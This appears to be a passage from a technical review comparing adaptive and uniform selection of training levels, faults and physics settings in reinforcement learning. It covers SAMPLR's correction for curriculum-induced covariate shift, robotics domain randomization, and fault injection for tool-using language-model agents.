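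Episodes for the Spot robot lasted 780 steps instead of 300. All 14 training methods had success rates within 3.8 percentage points of one another on random levels at a quarter of full difficulty. Gilewicz and colleagues lengthened the episodes because Spot's top commanded speed is low for its size, so they changed the robot and the episode length together. Every method also succeeded on less than 18% of those levels, which leaves little room for differences. The near-tie is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of episode length.

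In a broader test, *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) compared uniform randomization with level replay, learnability and learning progress, which favors tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. Its long games were NetHack, a dungeon game that can take a human player more than 50,000 steps to win, and Neural MMO, in which 128 agents share a world. No adaptive method gave a lasting gain over uniform randomization in either game. In NetHack, learnability and learning progress sped up early training but ended with lower scores.

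The researchers tuned every adaptive method separately for each game, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result. They could still have missed small gains. A NetHack run took about 60 hours on a graphics processor, and their compute totals imply only about five runs per method.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the NetHack result to the methods being able to choose only the random seed that generates the dungeon. Two games from the same seed can diverge within a few steps, so the seed has little influence on how hard the rest of the game will be. Likewise, a map in Neural MMO may matter less than what the other 127 agents do. This problem should be smaller for the trip agent, because an injector can place a fault at step 15 and so control part of what happens late in the run, provided the agent gets that far.

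The scores were also a poor fit for these games. Learnability is calculated from a success rate, which neither game provides, so the researchers substituted the agent's return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In NetHack they divided the return by 1,000. A seed on which the agent earned exactly 500 points every time would get the highest possible learnability, although its results never vary.

Adaptive selection clearly beat uniform randomization in Crafter, the simpler game on which Craftax builds. In episodes of up to 1,500 steps, the agent received a series of tasks, such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe, and had at most 300 steps for each. The task list had 105 possible tasks and 1,024 impossible ones. Uniform randomization drew impossible tasks about 91% of the time and barely did better than random play. Learnability did best among the success-based and value-based scores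 used to select tasks.

The rarity of useful tasks explains that result better than episode length does. Because 105 of the 1,129 tasks were useful, a perfect selector could provide up to 10.75 times as much useful practice as uniform selection, whatever the episode length. Removing the impossible tasks would provide much of that gain, but the comparison had no arm that drew uniformly from the 105 possible tasks.

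Crafter's tasks also build on one another. For example, an agent needs a stone pickaxe to collect iron. OpenAI's *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) had used the same kind of structure in Minecraft. Selecting tasks by learning progress, together with a bonus for obtaining items the agent couldn't yet get reliably, led to far higher performance than uniform baselines. Because the bonus also changed training, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Both games reward an agent for each stage it completes, whereas the trip agent earns nothing until the whole trip succeeds. Rewarding each completed booking would give a selector more to measure on long trips, because a run that failed at step 60 would still show which earlier faults the agent had survived.

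## Can adaptive selection teach the wrong fault frequencies?

Adaptive selection changes how often each fault occurs in training, and an agent learns from those frequencies as well as the faults. In Craftax, for example, ACCEL's edited practice levels gave the agent diamonds far more often than ordinary levels did. Such a shift does little harm if the agent can see which fault it faces, but it can do serious harm if two faults look the same and need different responses, because the best response then depends on which fault is more common.

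### A timeout with two causes

Suppose the trip agent tries to book a flight and the call times out. In real use, 90% of these timeouts are temporary and clear on a retry. The other 10% are permanent, because the airline's booking service is down for the day. The error message is the same in both cases. The agent can retry, or it can immediately switch to a more expensive flight on another airline.

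A successful retry is worth 10 points and the expensive flight is worth 6. Retrying a dead service takes so long that the expensive flight sells out too, and the agent gets 0.

| Response | Temporary timeout | Permanent timeout | Average in use (10% permanent) | Average in training (50% permanent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Always switch | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Retry 40% of the time | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

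In use, the agent should always retry. An agent that does so fails only on permanent timeouts, so a selector that looks for failures will favor them. Switching earns more than retrying once permanent timeouts make up more than 40% of training, so if the selector raises their share to half, the agent learns to switch. In use, it then earns 3 fewer points per timeout, a third less than it could, and 90% of the calls it gives up on would have worked.

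If the agent always retries, its regret is 6 on a permanent timeout and 0 on a temporary one, so a selector that maximizes regret picks permanent timeouts. Once the agent always switches, its regret is 4 on a temporary timeout and 0 on a permanent one, so the selector picks temporary ones. The selector and agent balance when 40% of training timeouts, rather than half, are permanent and the agent retries 40% of the time. That agent averages 7.2 points in use, 1.8 below the best. Training may also never reach this balance and instead keep alternating between always retrying and always switching.

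### Why a visible cause removes the problem

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system gets in training and those it gets in use. Their example is a self-driving car that trains on icy roads far more often than it will encounter them in use. Because ice is hard to spot, the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

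They write the value of a policy π, after the agent has seen a history τ, as

V(π | τ) ∝ Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

The sum runs over the possible hidden settings θ, here a temporary or a permanent timeout. P(θ) is how often a setting occurs, P(τ | θ) is the chance that the setting produces the history τ the agent has seen, and V(π | τ, θ) is the return policy π would get if θ were the true setting. Selection changes only P(θ). These frequencies affect how much each setting counts when the history fits several, but if it fits only one, a single term remains and its frequency can't change which policy is best.

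A partial clue reduces the damage. Suppose 80% of temporary timeouts come with a suggested waiting time, but only 10% of permanent ones do. When the clue is present, the agent should retry under either mix. When it is absent, 67% of timeouts are temporary in use but only 18% are in half-and-half training, so the agent still learns to switch when it should retry. But only 27% of timeouts in use lack the clue, and retrying those is only slightly better than switching, so the loss falls from 3 points per timeout to 0.18.

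### Training on consequences at the real odds

The simplest correction, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, samples the hidden setting at its real frequency instead of letting the selector choose it. For the trip agent, the selector could still choose the step at which a timeout occurs, but 10% of timeouts would be permanent regardless of the step. This restores the real odds but gives the agent little practice with permanent failures.

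Their own method, Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR), keeps that practice. It chooses levels as the robust version of level replay does, and then corrects every step of a replayed level:

1. Calculate how likely each hidden setting is, from the real frequencies and what has happened in the run so far.
2. Draw a hidden setting at those odds.
3. Copy the current state of the run into a second simulator that uses the drawn setting.
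4. Apply the agent's action there and record the reward and the next state.
5. Train the agent on these recorded results, and use them to score the level.

The main run continues with the setting that the selector chose. Suppose the selector plants a permanent timeout in every run. When the agent retries, the second simulator redraws the cause of the timeout, and the retry earns 10 points nine times in ten, so the agent learns to retry. In the main run, the booking service stays down. If a failed retry left time to recover, the agent would practice that recovery after every retry, whereas under naive grounding it would practice it after one retry in ten.

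Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium, the agent acts nearly optimally for the real frequencies, even on rare levels. The method needs a simulator that can return to any given state, and either the real frequencies or an estimate of them from samples. They warn that a biased estimate will bias the agent.

Redrawing the cause of a tool fault is easy, because the injector decides what a retry returns. Learning from the redrawn result is harder, because SAMPLR uses the agent's value estimate to evaluate the state that follows, and GRPO trains no value function. A trainer using GRPO would have to finish a separate rollout from each redrawn state, so naive grounding is probably more practical for language-model agents.

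### Fruit and black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested the correction in two simulated domains, with ten runs per method. In both domains, uniform randomization drew the hidden settings at their real frequencies.

In the fruit task, the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana earns 10 when correct. The agent can't see which is correct, so it should always eat the banana, which earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. After 200 million steps, uniform randomization had leveled off at a return of about 1.0, because the agent struggled to learn its way through the rooms. Uncorrected replay did worse. It kept changing which fruit was usually correct, like the selector that changes sides in the timeout example.

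Replay with naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this task, kept the apple's share at 70% while still favoring layouts with more rooms. Its agents solved more complex layouts and ate the banana whenever they got through the rooms. The benefit was smaller when the apple's real share was further from 10/13 (about 77%), where the two fruits have equal expected reward. Near that point, a small shift in frequency is enough to change the best choice.

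The second domain is car racing with black ice, which stops the car from accelerating or braking and doesn't appear in its camera image. In training, about 6% of track tiles had ice on average. The test used longer Formula 1 tracks with ice at the training rate and at much higher rates. The table gives average returns and standard errors.

| Ice on test tracks | Uniform randomization | Uncorrected replay | Replay, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
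|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Uncorrected replay scored below uniform randomization in every row, but never by more than about 1.6 standard errors, so harm on this task is likely but not certain. SAMPLR's lead over uniform randomization is clearest at 40% and 60% ice, where it is about 2.5 standard errors. The paper reports p < 0.001 at those two rates, a stronger result than these standard errors over ten runs support.

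This shift went the opposite way from the one in the self-driving example. Uncorrected replay showed the agent less ice than uniform randomization did, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. A developer therefore can't assume that a selector will always choose the harder fault too often.

Naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR with the usual amount of ice. SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods, and drove better only when ice was much more common than in training.

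### When a shift in frequencies does no harm

The cause of many tool errors is clear from the error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents respond to failed tool calls, separates transient errors such as rate limits, which should clear, from unrecoverable ones such as permission denials, where the agent should stop and tell the user. A selector can inject either kind at any frequency without changing the right response to the other. Errors such as a missing file have no single correct response, so their frequencies matter.

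When the agent can see the cause of a fault, training at the real frequencies can even be the worse choice. Suppose permanent timeouts carry a clear message but make up only 1% of all timeouts. An agent that ignores the message and always retries averages 9.90 points, while a perfect agent averages 9.96. Training could easily stop at the always-retry policy, and the agent would then earn nothing throughout a long outage.

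Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result. If the levels that reveal a bad habit are rare enough in a fixed training mix, an agent can be close to optimal in training and still have the habit. An agent whose largest regret is close to the minimum can't have the habit, whatever mix of levels it meets in use. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based selection was more robust than uniform randomization, though it sometimes failed. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens by the smallest regret that any single policy could achieve, which is 2.4 points for the ambiguous timeout.

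The real odds also don't matter if the developer cares only about the worst case. Always switching guarantees 6 points on either kind of timeout, while always retrying guarantees nothing. By that standard, an agent that learned to switch from half-and-half training would be right, even though it loses 3 points per timeout on average.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies timeouts where the agent doesn't know whether the first call went through, so a retry might make a duplicate booking. An idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request, can make the retry safe either way, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The test scores each decision in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent saw, so it needs no estimate of how common each situation is.

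### Equal weights are not real frequencies

Uniform randomization can also teach the wrong fault frequencies when its weights are only a convention. If a list of faults includes one temporary and one permanent timeout, drawing them equally often gives the same half-and-half mix as the selector, and the agent learns to give up. Under the principle of insufficient reason, equal weights express ignorance of the real frequencies. In the racing task, a trainer with no data on ice might have drawn the rate evenly between 0% and 100%, which would have put ice on half the tiles on average, eight times the real share.

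Fault injectors for language-model agents often use such conventions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test suite in which timeouts clear on 50% of retries. At that rate, retrying once would earn the trip agent 5 points on average, less than switching. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) starts instead from 177,700 logged tool results, including 24,510 errors. It then injects eight families of failure in equal proportion so that the agent sees enough of the rare ones. Equal proportions are good for teaching recovery from errors the agent can tell apart, but they teach the wrong odds for errors that look alike.

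Drawing each call's fault independently can also mislead an agent, because real outages persist from one call to the next. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compares a recorded outage history with a constant failure probability for applications built from long chains of services. The recorded history led to less than a tenth as many retries but 100 times more failures than the constant probability. An agent trained with independent faults would probably overestimate how often retries work, the reverse of the error in the timeout example.

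An agent can also learn the overall rate of faults. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) injected random tool failures while training a small model, then tested it without any. Performance held up at training failure rates of 5% or less and fell clearly at 10%. Training was also slower and less stable at 10%, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to expect failures or had just learned less.

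### Other corrections

A trainer can instead use importance weighting, which Uesato and colleagues used to get an unbiased failure rate from a skewed search. In half-and-half training, each temporary timeout would count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each permanent one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times, so retrying would average 9 points again. But the weights also cut each permanent timeout's effect on training to a fifth, which removes much of the reason for selecting them.

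Weighting also makes the estimates noisier, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them more even and reduces the noise but introduces some bias. In the timeout example, a power of 0.2 is enough to make retrying the better choice.

Work since 2025 seems to have focused more on related problems than on SAMPLR itself. *GACL* (2025), a method for training robots, draws a real-world task with a fixed probability and lets a regret-seeking teacher choose the rest. Mixing in real tasks reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If half of the timeouts come from real use and the teacher makes all the others permanent, 55% are permanent and the trip agent still learns to switch. With three quarters from real use, the share falls to 32.5% and the agent learns to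 retry. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses the similar phrase "curriculum-induced distribution shift", but it refers to the instability that a changing mix of levels adds to training.

SAMPLR's correction assumes that every setting found in real use keeps some chance of selection, so it doesn't help with faults the selector has stopped choosing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show how this assumption can fail. They mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones where the agent has to guess which arm hides the goal. Guessing leaves a regret of 1.0 that no training can remove, while regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. Replay with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary ones. Similarly, a selector could keep choosing an ambiguous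 timeout with a permanent regret of 2.4 over a garbled reply with a regret of 2, even though the agent could learn to handle the garbled reply.

Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, trains on the levels with the highest regret, then excludes any level the agent can't distinguish from those and repeats the process on the rest. Its agents solved more of the ordinary mazes, but it doesn't restore real frequencies, so the trip agent would still retry only 40% of the time. They built their tests to show the problem, and note that it hasn't been a major one in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too rough for training to keep returning to the same levels where the agent can't improve.

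## What has robotics found?

People who train robots in simulation rarely know how often each condition occurs in reality. They can measure the properties of a robot's motors, joints and floor only roughly, so they train it on a range of values. Several studies, some on real robots, have compared uniform and adaptive sampling from that range. The results depend heavily on how carefully the researchers set the range for uniform sampling.

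### Why robots train on randomized physics

Reinforcement learning takes far more trial and error than a real robot can do quickly or safely, so most of it happens in simulation. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a policy that relies on the simulator's errors will fail on hardware. If the simulator's settings are randomized, the policy has to work under many versions of the physics, one of which may be close to reality.

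The gap between simulation and reality can be large. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI trained a model to estimate a cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomized training images, the model's error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Randomizing the training images changed these errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. *SHOES* (2026), which presents a method for adapting legged robots to their own hardware, calls randomization a standard recipe for walking robots.

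Randomization doesn't always help, though. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) compared walking policies for a four-legged robot trained with and without randomized physics, using three training runs per setting. In simulated tests, randomization made no difference to most kinds of robustness, even to changes it had covered in training. The exception was robustness to delay in the control loop.

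### What tuning a uniform range involves

With uniform randomization, the trainer must choose which parameters to vary and how widely. If a range is too narrow, the real robot's value may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the policy has to be safe under physics the robot will never encounter, and may become slow and cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the real robot's important properties, then randomizing whatever remains uncertain.

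A randomization range can also cover the wrong values. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives examples for walking robots. If the simulated ground has too much friction, the robot learns to rely on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and it falls. If the simulated load is too heavy, the robot learns a gait that tips it over.

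*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) measured how the width of the randomization range affects one walking humanoid's error in forward speed. The error was 0.35 meters per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a range tuned for that robot, and 0.27 with a wide one. An adaptive method tested only against the narrow range could therefore cut the error by about 40% by finding a better range.

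*AffordSim* (2026) varied a range for a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The researchers trained several models on simulated demonstrations, with the banana's position varying over different distances, and then placed the real banana anywhere within a 10-centimeter window. These are the results for Pi 0.5, the model that did best:

| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Successes in 10 real trials |
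|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 |

The best range was twice as wide as the window in the real trials, but neighboring rows differ by at most two successes, so the position of the peak is uncertain. The drawback of a wide range is clearer, since the 30-centimeter range took nine times as many demonstrations as the 10-centimeter one and produced one more success.

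Which parameters matter depends on the task. For Pi 0.5, leaving out position variation cut real successes from five to one, while leaving out lighting variation reduced them by only one. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied five factors and found the largest gains from camera position and table height, both in simulation and on a real robot. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) found that varying surface textures and adding distracting objects both mattered for estimating an object's position and orientation in cluttered real scenes.

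Researchers put very different amounts of work into these choices. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its ranges "were not extensively tuned". *HuMBLE* (2026) ran its policy on a real humanoid, found that the ankles moved too stiffly, and added random terrain roughness to the training, which is adaptive selection done by hand. A carefully tuned uniform range may therefore be the result of several rounds of adaptation that step counts don't include.

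### Active Domain Randomization

In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta and colleagues replaced uniform sampling with a sampler that learns which settings to try within a hand-set range. Each round works as follows:

1. A group of 10 or 15 small policies, called particles, each propose a setting by slightly changing their previous proposal.
2. The agent runs once under each proposed setting and once in a reference environment with the default settings.
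3. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates from the agent's behavior which of the two environments each run came from.
4. Each particle earns more reward the more confidently the discriminator recognizes its run as a randomized one.
5. The agent trains on the randomized runs, and the particles and the discriminator are updated too.

A term in the particles' update pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same setting. The reward measures how much the agent's behavior in a setting differs from its behavior in the reference environment. As the agent gets better at a difficult setting, this difference shrinks and the particles shift to other settings.

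However, an impossible setting will also always make the agent behave differently. In a simulated moon-landing task, the researchers first let the engine's strength vary from 6 to 20 (the default is 13). The sampler concentrated on the weakest engines, which make a safe landing almost impossible, and the resulting agents were poor. The researchers then raised the lower limit to 8. They present this as a way to detect a badly set range before trying the agent on a robot, which seems fair, but it also means the method needed a person to set the range.

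They ran simulated experiments with five training runs per method and tested the agents on settings chosen to be hard:

| Task | What varied | Training range | Hard test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Engine strength | 8 to 20 | 8 to 11 |
| Pushing a puck | Friction and damping of the puck | 0.67 to 1 times the default | 0.5 to 0.67 times the default |
| Reaching with a four-joint arm | Eight joint settings | Damping 0.3 to 2 times and torque 1 to 4 times the default | Damping 0.2 times the default, default torque |

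The learned sampler did better than uniform sampling on the hard settings of all three tasks, and its results varied less between runs. In the puck task, the uniformly trained agent lost skills it had learned earlier in training. The hard settings for the puck and the arm lay outside the training range, so these tests measure extrapolation as well as robustness.

The moon-landing task included a control agent trained uniformly on engine strengths from 8 to 11 only. The adaptive agent nearly matched it, while the agent trained uniformly on 8 to 20 failed with weak engines. A better fixed range would therefore have been enough to produce the gain. Choosing that range requires knowing that weak engines are the hard case, which was easy to find out with one parameter but would be much harder with the arm's eight.

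The break-even rule suggests that the sampler had limited room to improve on uniform sampling there. Every trained agent solved the task at engine strengths above 12, so only the weaker engines, about a third of uniform draws, still gave useful practice. The runs in the reference environment roughly double the number of simulated steps without training the agent, so the sampler would have to pick weak engines about two thirds of the time to tie with uniform sampling at equal steps. It sampled almost evenly for the first 650,000 of the million training steps, so any gain in useful practice came late.

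The researchers tested the five policies from each method on a small real robot arm without further training. Each policy attempted 25 random goals at each setting of motor torque (for reaching) or puck friction (for pushing), for a total of 125 trials per method and setting. The adaptive policies did better than the uniform ones or about as well, and their results varied less. But each method's 125 trials come from only five training runs. The paper plots the means and the spread but doesn't tabulate them.

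*Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to choose goals as well as physics. One copy of the agent, Alice, sets a goal by reaching it in the reference environment, and another, Bob, tries to reach it under randomized physics. Alice and the particles earn a reward proportional to max(0, t_b − t_a), where t_a and t_b are the times Alice and Bob take. The extended method beat uniform randomization on the same two real tasks, with four training runs per method and 25 real trials per policy.

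Much of that gain may have come from choosing goals adaptively. A version that did this but never varied the physics also beat uniform randomization in simulation, and on the real reaching task it was sometimes as good as the full method. When the researchers carefully adjusted the range of puck friction, uniform and adaptive sampling drew the hard settings about equally often. With an unadjusted range, uniform sampling kept drawing physically unstable settings, which the adaptive method avoided. This is a little surprising, because Alice never plays under the randomized physics, so an impossible setting should earn her a high reward. For this test, the paper shows only how often each method drew each setting, not how much the unstable settings hurt the robot's performance.

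### Fitting the range to real data

Some robotics methods described as adaptive estimate the real robot's physical properties from a few recorded movements and then randomize around the estimates. Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022) compared four of them in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*. Online methods collect new data with each policy they train, while offline methods work from a fixed set of recordings.

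| Method | Type | How it sets the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SimOpt | Online | Shifts it until simulated runs resemble runs on the target robot |
| BayRn | Online | Tries several ranges and uses the policies' returns on the target robot to choose the next |
| DROID | Offline | Replays recorded actions in simulation and searches for physics that give the same movements |
| DROPO | Offline | Resets the simulator to each recorded state and finds the distribution that best predicts the next one |

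The benchmark used a second copy of the simulator, with different settings, in place of a real robot. It had four tasks: a one-legged hopper with 4 unknown parameters, a running "half-cheetah" with 8, a two-legged walker with 13 and a humanoid with 30. The researchers tested each task in its plain form, with noisy measurements, and with some parameters wrong by 20% and left out of the fitting. Each method could collect at most five runs of 200 steps, about ten seconds of movement. The results are averages over three random seeds.

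DROPO had the highest average return. In the plain and noisy versions, it solved all four tasks with data from a single run. SimOpt solved every task in the plain version within five runs but did poorly on the humanoid under the harder conditions, because a poor intermediate policy collects poor data. DROID was unstable on the harder tasks. BayRn did worse as the number of parameters grew, although it was the best method on the hopper when some parameters were wrong. DROPO needs full knowledge of the robot's state at every step, several extra runs to set one of its own parameters, and more computation.

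The uniform baseline was the average performance of ten policies, each trained on a range with randomly chosen limits. The researchers describe it as equivalent to a random search with ten tries, but such a search would keep the best of the ten policies. The baseline therefore measures the performance of an arbitrary range, not a tuned one. BayRn also started with the ten policies' results on the target, so it had more information than the other methods.

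DROPO and DROID fit the distribution once and then train one policy on it. The policy's successes and failures never change that distribution, so DROPO's first place is evidence that a better range helps, not that continuing adaptation does. The equivalent for the trip agent would be to estimate how often each fault occurs from logs of real tool calls and keep those frequencies fixed throughout training.

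Work from 2026 makes more use of the real robot. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a legged robot's policy with real-world data instead of relying on a fixed range, and *SHOES* continues training a simulation-trained policy on the robot. Both change the policy after simulated training ends, so they don't show how to choose the simulated environments.

### Widening the range as the robot succeeds

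The only real-world data that OpenAI's widening method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* needs are the measurements that set its starting point. The method tests the policy at the edges of the current range and widens or narrows the range depending on how well the policy does there. OpenAI compared it with a hand-tuned uniform range on a simpler task, turning a block in a robot hand to match a series of target orientations. Each trial ended after at most 50 successes in a row. Each row of the table gives means and standard errors over ten trials of one policy on the real robot.

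| Policy | Training time | Successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned range, earlier hardware | Not given | 18.8 ± 5.4 |
| The same policy, new hardware | Not given | 4.0 ± 1.7 |
| Hand-tuned range, retrained for the new setup | 13.8 days | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Widening range | 13.8 days | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Widening range, trained longer and at larger scale | Not given | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

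At equal training time, the widening range scored five times as high as the hand-tuned one. But OpenAI says it had not adjusted the hand-tuned range to the changed hardware, so the comparison used an outdated range. On its original hardware, the hand-tuned range had scored 18.8, more than the widening range scored in the equal-time comparison. The largest widening run, which had more training, beat 18.8 by about 1.6 standard errors. The clearest benefit is that the widening method did well on the new hardware without the months of manual tuning behind the earlier result.

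The same paper includes a comparison in which the old hand-tuned ranges were probably less outdated. Models estimated the block's orientation and position from real images. The model trained with widening ranges had errors of 5.1 degrees and 7.9 millimeters, compared with 5.2 degrees and 8.5 millimeters for a model trained for about as long on hand-tuned ranges. Adaptive selection helped very little here.

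OpenAI compared the method with constant levels of randomization by taking the ranges it had reached at four points in training, holding each one fixed, and training a new policy from scratch on each. In simulated tests, the policy whose range widened during training improved much faster than all four, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. How the range widens therefore matters as well as how wide it gets, although OpenAI didn't test a fixed schedule for widening it.

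Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, introduced DORAEMON, which makes the training distribution as broad as it can while the policy still succeeds in at least half of its runs. An average of one half can hide a mixture of mastered and impossible settings, though. The method estimates success from the training runs themselves, so it needs no extra steps. The researchers trained a robot arm in simulation to push a box with an unknown center of mass, varying 17 parameters, and tested it on a real arm:

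| Training method | Success rate in simulation | Successes in 30 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 4 |
| Uniform over the full range | 0.02% | 0 |
| OpenAI's widening method | 30% | 8 |
| LSDR, which adjusts the distribution to do well on a reference range | 38% | 14 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 |

All ten policies trained uniformly on the full, untuned range failed to learn anything useful, and training without any randomization worked better. The experiment didn't test a narrower uniform range, which is what a roboticist would try next. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real robot arm is about one standard error, so the real trials alone aren't enough to conclude that it performs better.

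The simulated tests give better evidence about adaptation itself. On six standard tasks, with ten training runs per method, DORAEMON always beat uniform sampling over the full range, even where its own distribution eventually became just as broad. In those cases, the gain must have come from broadening the distribution gradually.

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced a different kind of adaptive training, in which a second agent, an adversary, is trained to apply forces that disrupt the robot. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta and colleagues argue that this kind of contest can make training unstable and that a fully trained adversary would overpower any new agent. They didn't test it, though, so their results don't show how it compares with uniform sampling. OpenAI used randomly initialized networks instead of a trained adversary to generate disturbing forces, so the forces were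 varied but not adaptive.

### A robot with a broken leg

Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) ran the robotics experiment closest to fault injection, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*. In each training run, they multiplied the motor output of one leg of a simulated four-legged robot by k, where 1 is normal and 0 is a dead leg. They compared training without faults, uniform sampling of k from 0 to 1.5, a fixed schedule that moved k steadily, and an adaptive schedule that moved k only when the robot's average return passed a threshold. They trained five robots per method and tested each in 100 trials, both undamaged and with k between 0 and 0.5.

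Uniform sampling did worse than training without faults, even on damaged robots. The adaptive schedule did best in every test when it started with a dead leg and moved toward a healthy one. A fixed schedule in the same direction earned more reward than fault-free training, but its robots didn't walk as far. Few comparisons include a fixed schedule as a control, and this one suggests that adjusting the pace to the robot's progress improved results beyond what the order of faults alone achieved.

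The direction of the schedule mattered more than whether it was adaptive. When the adaptive schedule ran from healthy to dead, the usual order from easy to hard, the robots didn't learn to walk. The researchers suspected that ending on a dead leg ruined what the robots had learned, so they repeated the experiment without any k below 0.5 in training. Rewards rose for the uniform method and for both schedules in both directions, even in tests with a nearly dead leg, so this robot was better prepared for losing a leg by practicing with a weakened one than with a dead one.

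## What do experiments with language-model agents show?

The severity and choice of faults matter for language-model agents, as they do for robots, which learned more in Okamoto and colleagues' experiments from practicing with a weakened leg than with one that didn't work at all. But each rollout of a language-model agent takes far more computation than a simulated walk. Two experiments from 2026 trained such agents against deliberate faults. Zhou and colleagues chose the faults uniformly at random, while *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) increased the noise as the agent learned to cope with it. Neither group trained an agent against a generator that learns which faults to inject. Researchers have, however, compared adaptive and uniform ways of choosing which problem a model should practice next.

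### Training on evenly drawn disturbances

Zhou and colleagues sort their 22 disturbances by what each one changes. Four alter the text the agent reads, for example by adding typos to the user's request. Six add a confusing tool to the list, such as one with the same name as the right tool. Six attach misleading information to the tools, such as a name that makes the wrong tool sound cheap or fast. The other six are runtime errors, in which the agent's first tool call returns an error message.

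They started from a published recipe that uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 tool-calling examples. They kept the recipe but replaced either all or about half of the examples with disturbed ones, drawn uniformly from the 16 types that aren't runtime errors. They excluded runtime errors because those need a live exchange between the agent and its tools, and the training examples are fixed texts.

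The test has 199 short questions and 3,522 disturbed versions of them. In the table, the accuracy after a runtime error is the clean accuracy minus the reported loss.

| Training of the 3B model | Clean questions | All disturbed questions | After a runtime error | Loss from runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 0.608 | 0.390 | 0.371 | 0.237 |
| Clean examples | 0.638 | 0.404 | 0.323 | 0.315 |
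| Half disturbed examples | 0.658 | 0.461 | 0.426 | 0.232 |
| All disturbed examples | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.231 |

Training on disturbed examples raised accuracy on disturbed questions by about six points, while accuracy on clean questions changed by less than the uncertainty. The loss from runtime errors fell about 27%, from 0.315 to 0.231, even though the training examples included none.

This transfer is less impressive given the top row, where the model lost only 0.237 to runtime errors before any tool training. Training on clean examples made it worse at recovering from these errors, and training on disturbed examples mostly avoided that harm. After a runtime error, the model trained on disturbed examples was still about four points more accurate than the untrained model. The reported intervals on these losses are about seven points either way and cover only the choice of test questions,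 not variation between training runs.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence, and their failure counts support this. Out of 1,194 tests with a runtime error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 and the model trained on disturbed examples failed 702. The whole improvement came from giving up less often, since failures with no second tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

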